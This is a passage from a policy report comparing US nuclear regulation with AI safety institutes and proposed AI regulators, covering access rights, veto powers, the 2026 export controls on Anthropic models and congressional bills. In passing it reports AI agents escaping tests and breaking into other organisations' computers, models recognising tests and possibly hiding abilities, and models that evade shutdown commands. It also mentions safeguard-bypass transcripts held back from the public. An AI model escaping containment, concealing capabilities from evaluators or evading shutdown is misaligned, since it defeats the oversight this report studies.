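| Words that bypass the safeguards, with transcripts (200 pages) | Could help attackers and still works occasionally | 30 August |
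| Description of the safety filter (6 pages) | Trade secret, supported by the company's sworn statement | 1 June the following year |

By 30 August the company has fixed the remaining weakness, so AISI publishes an outline of the method for other developers to learn from. If the tests had produced usable biological instructions, AISI would keep them in the restricted file indefinitely, and the reviewers would confirm once a year that they were still dangerous.

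If the company had released the model without improving the filter, AISI would have faced a harder choice. Attackers would learn from the 8-out-of-10 figure that a way around the safeguards exists, though not what it is. Skilled attackers would probably assume this anyway, and customers would have good reason to want to know. AISI should therefore at least disclose that a serious weakness remained at release. If it thought the exact figure would attract more attempts, it should give that figure only to the reviewers.

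For a downloadable model, AISI would have to keep the method secret for much longer, because a fix would not reach copies already in use. The public would then depend on the reviewers to confirm that AISI was withholding a dangerous method rather than an embarrassing result.

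## Legal power to refuse and guaranteed access to models

When the company in the last example refused to let AISI read its model's reasoning, AISI could publish the refusal but could not overrule it. AISI lacked authority, the legal power to get what it needs and to make companies act on the result. Parliament could make AISI more independent by giving it a fixed-term director, funding from a levy and an open docket, but these would not give it authority.

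### What a nuclear regulator can order

Nobody can run a commercial reactor in the United States without a licence, and the NRC can refuse, suspend or revoke one. It can demand written answers under oath and order a running plant to shut down. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

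The NRC also has resident inspectors who work at the plants full-time. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the operator must give them an office and "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular employees, as long as the inspectors follow security and radiation rules. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it expects to cut routine inspection hours by 38%, but two resident inspectors will remain at each operating plant.

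The threat of losing the licence makes the other powers effective. The AI Now Institute makes a similar point about the US Food and Drug Administration, whose "big stick" is its ability to keep a drug off the market. Rost, drawing on the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into an overseer's ability to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences. AISI can do the first when companies agree, but has no legal means of doing the other two.

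### Two imaginary AI bodies

An AI testing body could be completely insulated from politics, with no minister able to dismiss its director, cut its budget or edit its reports, and still see only the models that companies choose to show it. Its only power would be to publish what it finds. Another body could belong to a ministry that promotes AI, and the minister could dismiss its head at will, but its inspectors could enter any AI company, test any model and veto a release.

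In the table's invented example, companies develop 20 models, each with a flaw serious enough to justify stopping its release. Both bodies find the flaw in three-quarters of the models they examine. Companies show the insulated body 12 of the 20 models and heed two-thirds of its warnings.

| Body | Flawed models examined | Flaws found | Dangerous releases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated, sees only what companies show it | 12 | 9 | 6 |
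| In a ministry, minister allows 1 veto in 5 | 20 | 15 | 3 |
| In a ministry, minister allows 4 vetoes in 5 | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Insulated, with guaranteed access but no veto | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Insulated, with guaranteed access and a veto | 20 | 15 | 15 |

The ministry's body prevents more dangerous releases than the insulated body if the minister lets more than 40% of its vetoes stand. The threshold is 40% because companies show the insulated body 60% of flawed models and heed two-thirds of its warnings (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). It would be higher if companies showed the insulated body more of their flawed models or heeded more of its warnings.

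If the minister interferes only occasionally, the ministry's body therefore makes the public safer. But a minister is most likely to interfere when a veto would hurt an important company, which may also be when the veto matters most. Japan's NISA had legal powers over TEPCO but never told the company to prepare for severe flooding. The table also leaves out wrongful vetoes. A minister who controls a veto can use it to block a safe model from a company he dislikes, which the insulated body could not do.

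These considerations favour guaranteeing access first. In the example, access alone lets the insulated body prevent 10 dangerous releases instead of 6, without giving anyone the power to block a product. A veto should come only with protection from ministers, because a legislature that postpones that protection may take a long time to add it. Congress let the AEC license commercial reactors in 1954 but took twenty years to separate the agency's regulators from its promoters.

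### Access by permission

The British and American institutes still get access to models on the terms Nguyen and colleagues describe: at each company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, and one release at a time. A company that cooperated fully on its last model can therefore refuse to share the next one. It can also keep a powerful model for internal use and never submit it for testing. No government has anything like a resident inspector at an AI company, though some proposals would embed evaluators there.

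A body can also lose access even when the company wants to cooperate. In early June 2026, Anthropic offered the EU access to its Mythos model after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU lost that access within days, when the US government barred foreigners from using the model. A European right of access would not have helped, since Anthropic could not have obeyed both the EU and the US. Countries that rely on American models need an agreement with the US government as well as their own access law.

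### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU's rules for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand technical documents and other information from a company. If these are not enough, or if the scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself and require the company to provide access, including to source code. It can then require the company to fix a problem or, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would exceed €9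 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. He puts the maximum at 1% for companies that refuse to provide documents or access, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3% for those refusals too.

| Power | NRC | EU AI Office | AISI and its American counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a product before launch | Yes, by refusing a licence | No approval needed before launch | No |
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | No |
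| Examine the product | Yes, with inspectors at every plant | Yes, for a particular evaluation | Only if the company agrees |
| Stop a product already in use | Yes | Yes, in serious cases | No |
| Punish a refusal | Yes, with fines or loss of the licence | Yes, with fines | No |

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turn to these formal powers if the dialogues fail, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If a company promises during formal talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. This approach is sensible for an office with few evaluators. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

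The office is a milder version of the imaginary ministry body, because it has strong powers and sits in a department that promotes AI. It can't require a company to wait for its approval, so the public could be using a dangerous model for weeks before an evaluation is finished. Its most important test will be whether the Commission lets it restrict a popular model, particularly a European one.

### The American export controls of June 2026

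In early June, Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the voluntary scheme for testing AI models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order let officials help choose those partners but ruled out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. The president had dropped a plan for a 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

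Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone. Fable had been on general release for three days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail.

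*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' very different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

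Both governments' testers had examined Fable's safeguards before its launch, so they had evidence that might have helped settle the dispute. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the government never published its order, reasons or legal basis.

The Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The department can send one without public consultation. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests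 that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review, so Anthropic would have found the order hard to challenge in court.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic release Mythos to more than 100 American institutions. The department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. The department said it could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

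OpenAI received no such order, but at the government's request it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration reportedly approved a wider launch on 8 July. Later that month, the administration began deciding which organisations could use new models early, according to a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases.

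Adam Conner (2026) disagrees, calling the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare. He had made the case at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argued that no single step created a licence but that the steps together did, because every company had seen what happened to Anthropic and would be reluctant to refuse a request. The free-market R Street Institute also concluded that the Fable order was the kind of mandatory approval that the president had just ruled out.

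Conner's description fits the events of June and July, except that an ordinary licensing system tells applicants what standard they have to meet. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, it published its reasons and the operator could ask for a hearing. Anthropic received a letter that gave few reasons and then had to negotiate in private. The framework meant to set a regular process for such decisions is still secret.

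The decision was also not insulated from politics. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for the company, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the new restrictions. The restrictions may have been a justified response to a real danger, but the public had no independent finding to rely on. An order from a regulator protected from political pressure would have been more credible, including to people who distrusted Anthropic.

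Anthropic and OpenAI want a fixed process instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic supports giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Several bills would create such powers.

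A workable emergency rule might let the government suspend a model for 14 days if it gave the company written reasons at once. The government would need a published finding from the testing body to continue the suspension, and the company could ask a court to review it. Under this rule, the government would have had to publish evidence about Fable by 26 June or let the model return.

### Would legal powers cost the institutes their access?

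A common argument for keeping safety institutes powerless is that companies share more with a body that can't punish them. Elizabeth Kelly said in a 2024 interview with CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her institute on testing. Cooperation has sometimes been extensive. Anthropic says the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch.

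The institutes' lack of powers may not be why companies cooperate. Companies may want to show that regulation is unnecessary, and that motive would disappear if governments promised never to regulate. After the export controls ended, Anthropic proposed giving government partners wider early access to its models, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. This is only one case, and the company had just agreed to conditions for getting its models back, but it shows that coercion does not always reduce access. Goodwill has not given the institutes everything they need either, since AISI still lacked the access to study models' weights in early 2025.

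The argument is more convincing about candour than about access. A company facing a regulator may send lawyers to every meeting, hand over only what the law requires and stop writing down its engineers' worries. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by letting pilots report to a separate agency while the regulator keeps its powers. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, who were reluctant to admit them to the regulator that could suspend their licences.

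Britain could divide the work in the same way. AISI would continue to test models and talk informally with companies, while a separate regulator would have the power to demand access if a company refused. The law could guarantee AISI two weeks with each new frontier model before release, including a version without safeguards. It could also guarantee AISI the same access to the most capable models that companies use internally. Little would change for companies that already provide this access.

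Some companies might give AISI only the legal minimum, cutting a three-week test to two weeks. AISI could discourage this by publishing how much time and access each company gave it, as the notice in the tiered docket would do. The regulator would need protection from ministers before it received a veto, but it could begin enforcing access while Parliament debated that protection.

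## Differences between reactors and AI models that limit the comparison

Guaranteed access and a veto would give an AI regulator powers like the NRC's, but these powers may protect it less than they protect the NRC. The NRC regulates power stations, which change slowly and never move, whereas an AI model is software that its developer may replace within months.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

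Hatz found the 43 works in the review by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web, and then following up reference lists. A work qualified if its main purpose was to offer insights into AI risks or governance and it explicitly drew on nuclear experience. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI. This rule probably biases the sample slightly, because a scholar who concluded that nuclear history held no lessons for AI might not have recommended anything.

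The works cover the early development and control of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The domestic group is relatively new. The seven works Hatz cites from it recommend external oversight, deep technical expertise inside the regulator, and a duty on developers to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds. Some also draw on nuclear power for rules on liability and incident reporting.

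Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic" about adapting existing frameworks, but the lessons in the review do not cover how to appoint a regulator's heads or who should pay its staff. The optimism therefore applies to safety regulation in general and does not show that measures to keep a regulator independent would work for AI.

### Measuring the danger

Nuclear regulators can check a plant against numerical standards. US federal regulations generally limit the radiation dose a plant may give a member of the public to 0.1 rem (1 millisievert) a year, according to the eCFR. In 1986, the NRC's commissioners added safety goals that compare the risk from a plant with the risks people already face, according to the agency's *Nuclear Reactor Risk*. The yearly equivalents in the table are derived from the average American death rates in What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*.

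| What the NRC measures | Goal | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person nearby | At most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | 1 in 2 million a year |
| Death from cancer caused by the plant, for people nearby | At most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes | 1 in 500,000 a year |
| Serious damage to the reactor core | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | One in about 105 years across 95 reactors |
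| Large early release of radioactive material | Below 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | One in about 1,050 years across 95 reactors |

The last two goals are stand-ins for the first two, because engineers find it easier to estimate damage to a core than deaths in a town. To estimate core damage, they start with an event such as a power cut and multiply its frequency by the chance that each defence fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators fail in 1 case in 1,000, and the crew then fails to restore power in time in 1 case in 10. This chain would damage the core about 5 times in a million years, which is 5% of the allowance. The engineers add the frequencies of all the chains they can think of to get the plant's core-damage frequency.

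AI has no equivalent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. But *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that ability is only one part of risk. Suppose a model can break into 70% of weakly defended networks, criminals use it for 10,000 attempts a year, and 5% of their targets are weakly defended. They would succeed 350 times. If the company's safeguards stopped 98% of the attempts, they would succeed only 7 times, although the model's test score would be the same. Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities.

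Developers also often measure "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to some baseline, but choose different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each model were 10% more dangerous than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the danger would more than double after eight releases.

Rost notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but that a test that fails to find a dangerous ability in an AI model does not prove that the model lacks it. Rost also cites evidence that models can recognise tests with up to 80% accuracy.

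Poor measurement weakens openness most. A reader of the NRC's docket can check a plant's estimated risk against a published goal, but a reader of an AI report has to decide without one whether seven break-ins in ten attempts is too many. Poor measurement also makes expertise and secure tenure more important, because more depends on the judgement of particular people, and a minister can more easily present an unwelcome judgement as incompetence.

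Defenders of the comparison can reply that the NRC began work in 1975 without numerical safety goals. According to the NRC, it proposed them in 1982 and evaluated them for two years before adopting a final policy statement. The statement "was not a regulation", the NRC says, although it influenced later rules. The NRC was still discussing in 2000 whether to make preventing core damage a fundamental goal.

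Congress separated the regulator from the promoters well before anyone had agreed on how to measure the regulator's success. This is a good precedent for AI, but engineers in 1975 knew how a reactor worked, whereas Touzet and colleagues note that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic. Their proposal would narrow this gap by having developers estimate the likelihood and severity of specific scenarios, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

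### Licence reviews and release dates

The NRC has become much faster at approving reactors. It took almost four years to license Vogtle 3 and 4, but in September 2026 the NRC (2026) approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River after a 14-month review. Two months later it issued a construction permit for the four-reactor Long Mott plant in Texas on an 18-month schedule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The newer approvals were faster partly because of their type. Vogtle's licence covered operation as well as construction, while Long Mott's owner needs a separate licence before it can load fuel.

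AI companies work on a shorter timescale. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in late June 2026, and by 1 December AISI had tested two successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI would produce about five more models during a 14-month review.

A short test can take up a larger share of a model's commercial life than a long review does of a reactor's. An American reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and a 14-month review equals about 3% of that time. If a developer replaces a model after six months, a two-week test equals about 8% of the model's commercial life, and companies would keep pressing the regulator to shorten it.

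The pace of AI model releases rules out some forms of openness, especially hearings before each decision. At Vogtle, objectors filed their petition two months after the NRC's notice, and by then an AI company might have a newer model ready. The pace also strengthens the case for secure funding over several years, because a testing body that has to wait for the next budget to buy computing power will miss several models.

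A regulator could avoid much of the delay by approving a company's plans instead of every product. Rost describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer specifies in advance which changes it may make, and only changes outside that plan need a new review. The approach is promising, but the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, so its experience comes from much narrower systems.

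Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests starting the review before training. A company would notify the regulator of a large training run and submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, much as nuclear operators do before they build. Since training takes months, the regulator would have time to prepare its tests. It would still have to run them after training because, as Belfield acknowledges, developers often don't know what a model can do until then.

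### Copying and open release

Long Mott's reactors will stay in Calhoun County, Texas, for as long as they run, but a model's weights are a computer file that a thief can copy or a company can publish. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can then run the model, even in a country with no AI regulator. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Because openly released models can be copied, measures that protect a regulator's independence are less useful for decisions made after release. When the NRC closed Peach Bottom, the reactors stopped. If a regulator ordered a company to withdraw a downloadable model, the company could take down its own page but could not retrieve the copies. Protecting the regulator's director from dismissal would not make such an order effective. Levies also work badly, because a foreign developer that gives its weights away may have no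 local income to lose, so a threat to exclude it from the market would not make it pay.

Before release, however, secure tenure and openness matter more. The NRC will decide on Long Mott at least twice, before construction and before operation, and can close the plant later. An AI regulator would get one chance to stop a downloadable model, so the company and its political allies would concentrate their pressure on that decision.

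Belfield argues that frontier AI is very physical before the weights exist, because training needs huge data centres and advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. A government could therefore require large data centres to report big training runs, and could inspect them if necessary.

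This would help most in countries with many of the data centres. Britain could not have inspected the training of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in China. Belfield also says the approach depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. It would be much less useful if developers found cheaper training methods or spread the work across many small sites.

### The regulated companies

Frontier AI regulation would probably cover fewer and larger companies than reactor regulation does. Constellation, the largest operator, and about 20 other companies run American reactors, while Belfield expects frontier AI regulation to cover 5 to 10 of the world's largest companies. Constellation's revenue in 2024 was about $24 billion. Alphabet's yearly turnover is above €300 billion, judging by its maximum fine under the EU AI Act. Anthropic's reported computing contracts could be worth more than 500 times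 the NRC's annual budget.

The two industries also depend on governments in different ways. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited American nuclear operators' liability for an accident. Operators needed this protection and had good reason to stay on good terms with Congress. AI companies grew without such protection, and governments now want their models for public services and their investment for economic growth. An AI company's chief executive who dislikes a regulator's finding can probably get a meeting with the head of government.

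A levy is weaker when so few companies pay it, and the companies' high salaries make employment rules harder to maintain. But the companies' extensive political access gives ministers more reason to interfere, which strengthens the case for separation and secure tenure.

Japan's experience suggests that a company does not need great wealth to capture its regulator, since TEPCO was far smaller than Alphabet. The measures used to make nuclear regulators independent therefore responded to a problem that AI regulators also face, even if AI companies are richer.

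Rivalry between AI companies may also help a regulator. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one plant could harm all the operators. An AI company may instead win customers when a competitor's model fails a test, so it has a reason to tell the regulator about the competitor's weaknesses. The regulator would have to check such tips.

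Kierans and colleagues would limit AI companies' liability to encourage them to accept strict safety standards. This would give governments some of the bargaining power they have over reactor operators, but it would also give companies less reason to prevent accidents, since they would pay less for the damage.

### One hazard or many

A reactor's main hazard is a release of radioactive material. According to an NRC letter, the 1974 Act gave the agency "only one mission", to ensure that civilian nuclear power adequately protects the public and the environment. A general AI model can help with a tax return, a medical diagnosis or a cyberattack, and different regulators already oversee most of these activities.

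The danger can also depend more on how the software is used than on the software itself. Rost gives the example of facial recognition, which the EU AI Act treats as high-risk in policing but minimal-risk in a consumer photo app. Governments have organised AI oversight differently, with Spain creating a central agency and Finland dividing the work among its existing regulators.

AI is used in so many fields that expertise does less to protect a regulator's independence, because no single staff can know medicine, finance and network security equally well. This breadth also lets ministers get around the other protections by changing what the body studies. British ministers left bias out of AISI's scope without having to alter a report or dismiss anyone. A US president could not redirect the NRC away from reactor accidents so easily, because a statute sets its mission. An AI body therefore has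 a greater need for a legal mandate that lists the dangers it must test for.

One advantage of dividing the work among several regulators is that a company that captured the medical regulator would still face the financial one. But some of these regulators would have much weaker protections for their independence than others, and possibly none would take responsibility for a danger that crossed their boundaries.

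The EU's distinction between two kinds of risk could limit the problem. Kierans and colleagues explain that high-risk systems are dangerous because of a particular use, such as choosing job candidates, while "systemic risk" comes from the underlying model's abilities. A specialist body could handle systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave particular uses to existing regulators. AISI's work already roughly follows this pattern.

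A body with a narrow remit would be easier to staff and protect, but it might struggle to win public support. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality. Governments would need to show that someone else was handling those issues.

### The state's military interest

Military demand seems to be another difference. A government that wants powerful models for its armed forces may be reluctant to restrict the companies that make them, whereas a commercial power station has no such military value.

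Early nuclear regulators faced the same conflict, however. The AEC made nuclear weapons and helped develop submarine reactors while licensing civilian plants. In 1974 Congress gave the weapons work to the new development agency and civilian safety to the NRC. The military connection has since grown again. Under a final rule issued in October 2026, the NRC can draw on earlier authorisations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) when it reviews a commercial reactor of the same design.

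Critics of the nuclear analogy often have weapons in mind. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor objects that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. Kierans and colleagues reply by comparing AI with civilian power stations instead. This answers the objection for accidents, but it leaves out that a hospital and a military cyber unit can use the same AI model, whereas Congress could put bombs and power stations under different agencies because they were different objects.

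Separation therefore has to apply to roles. The armed forces could test a model for their own purposes, but they should not decide whether the public learns that it is dangerous. The American testing programme does not currently meet this standard, because the NSA's director controls its cyber assessments.

### Differences that count against independence itself

A difference between reactors and AI models is a reason not to aim for an independent regulator only if it means that companies or ministers would judge safety better than that regulator. The speed of AI development, the wealth of the companies and the breadth of their products are not reasons to think they would. These differences do affect how a regulator should organise its reviews, raise money and define its mandate.

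AI models can be copied, which limits the comparison further, but only for models that are already public. No regulator can recall those models, so protecting its power to do so would be pointless. A regulator could still warn hospitals and banks about attacks that the models make easier, and ministers who had encouraged the release might prefer to delay that warning.

The most serious challenge to the comparison is that measurement of AI models is weak. People accept decisions by unelected engineers partly because they expect them to know the answer. If judgements about AI were pure guesswork, an elected minister's guess would be as good as an official's, and voters could at least remove the minister.

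But some of the work is factual, such as establishing whether GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network. A minister has no more right to change that result than to change a reactor's temperature reading. Touzet and colleagues, however, leave policymakers to decide how much risk society should accept. The NRC's commissioners set their own safety goals in 1986, but people disagree much more about the dangers of AI, so a legislature should set the limits and an independent body should report whether a model stays within them.

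This division would no longer work if models could reliably hide their abilities from every test. An honest and well-protected institute would then publish reassuring results that were wrong, and its reputation for independence would lead more people to believe them. Rost argues that this possibility makes compulsory testing insufficient, though still necessary. Until testers can detect such concealment, they should state in each report which dangerous abilities the tests could have missed, and a company should not be able to cite a clean result as proof that its model is safe.

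## Proposals for a government AI commission or agency

Most of the current proposals for an American AI regulator date from September 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers that summer. President Trump opposed the idea, posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). The proposals describe in some detail what a regulator could do to AI companies, but are much vaguer about who could dismiss its head or cut its budget.

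### Commissions modelled on the NRC

Sunstein's proposed AI Regulatory Commission comes closest to the nuclear model. It would have five members because, in Sunstein's view, a group deliberates more than a single head and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules and impose fines, which companies could challenge in court. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and public versions.

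He calls his notes "preliminary, incomplete, and tentative", and says it is unclear whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license models. The NRC can rely on its fees because a company that stopped paying would risk its licence, so an AI commission without licensing power would need another way to make companies pay.

Sunstein would also have the commission consult the defence secretary, the secretary of state and the head of the White House budget office in certain cases. The first two could supply intelligence that the commission lacked. Consulting the budget office is riskier because it also decides how much money the president requests for each agency.

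His notes contrast the NRC, which Congress set up as an independent commission, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has a single head who answers to the president. Now that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss commissioners at will, the EPA may be the better guide to how an AI commission would behave. The EPA has regulatory powers and a large expert staff, but it has adopted or proposed a different rule on carbon emissions from power stations under each president since 2015.

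In June 2026 Representative Ro Khanna called for a body like the NRC or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity and gas sold across state lines. He named models more than he specified a design, but following either one would mean a five-member commission with staggered terms, a limit on how many members can belong to one party, and funding from industry charges.

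Unlike the NRC, FERC sits inside the Department of Energy. In 2017 the energy secretary asked it to make electricity markets pay coal and nuclear plants more. FERC refused unanimously in January 2018, although President Trump had nominated four of its five members. A commission can therefore resist the department that houses it, at least when its members have fixed terms and the president can't easily dismiss them. Members of an AI commission would no longer be protected from easy dismissal.

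### Bodies inside existing departments

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed two boards. His first bill, S. 5061, would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would require companies to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before launch, or pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026) records that Warner introduced the bill on 21 July and that it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

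The text that Senator Warner's office (2026) published defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could do so after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This definition is sensible because it doesn't depend on how much computing power a company used, but somebody has to test a model to know whether the law applies to it.

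Warner's second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would put an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

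Access would go to a civilian board instead of an intelligence agency, and the board would have more than twice as long to test. But the Commerce Department promotes the AI industry, and CAISI's reports stopped while it was part of that department.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Two days later Warner said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

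A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, S. 2938, would create a programme at the Department of Energy within 90 days to test advanced AI systems. The text on congress.wiki bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. At that minimum, a company would pay $365 million a year, far less than the €9 billion the EU could demand from Alphabet, so the ban on deployment is the more serious threat.

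The Energy Department's laboratories are well equipped to test AI systems, but the department descends from the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power and lost control of reactor safety in 1974. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley said he wanted "a little more process" around tests the administration was already doing informally.

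The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) from Trahan's office. This official would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators. Trahan prefers Commerce to the security agencies because its oversight would be visible to the public.

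*The Frontier Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions, which is too little to set a term of office, a budget or grounds for dismissal. This is a missed opportunity because Congress can still restrict the dismissal of "inferior officers", and an official appointed by a department head may be one.

### A power to block releases

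The most important talks in the Senate were among Cruz, Republican majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would legally require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on Reuters). A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the text, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

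That disagreement matters for independence because, if companies ran the tests, the official with the power to block a model would depend on the company for the evidence. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts, who would verify and test the models. The talks were at a standstill by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

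Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much stricter bill. It would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

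According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Senator Sanders's office, the bill would also add an advisory board of AI experts. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting around shutdown commands. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

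A separate department would have no duty to help the industry grow, so this proposal offers better separation from promoters than Warner's or Hawley's. But it offers the least protection from the president, who can dismiss any cabinet secretary at will. An unstaffed AI commission normally leaves companies free to release their models, but under the Sanders bill's pause, advanced development would stay frozen if a president never filled the department's posts. A president who wanted to end the pause would be tempted to appoint someone who would quickly write weak rules.

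The Sanders department would also cover models that a company uses only internally. Warner's 45 days of access start from a planned release, so they might not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### British and European proposals

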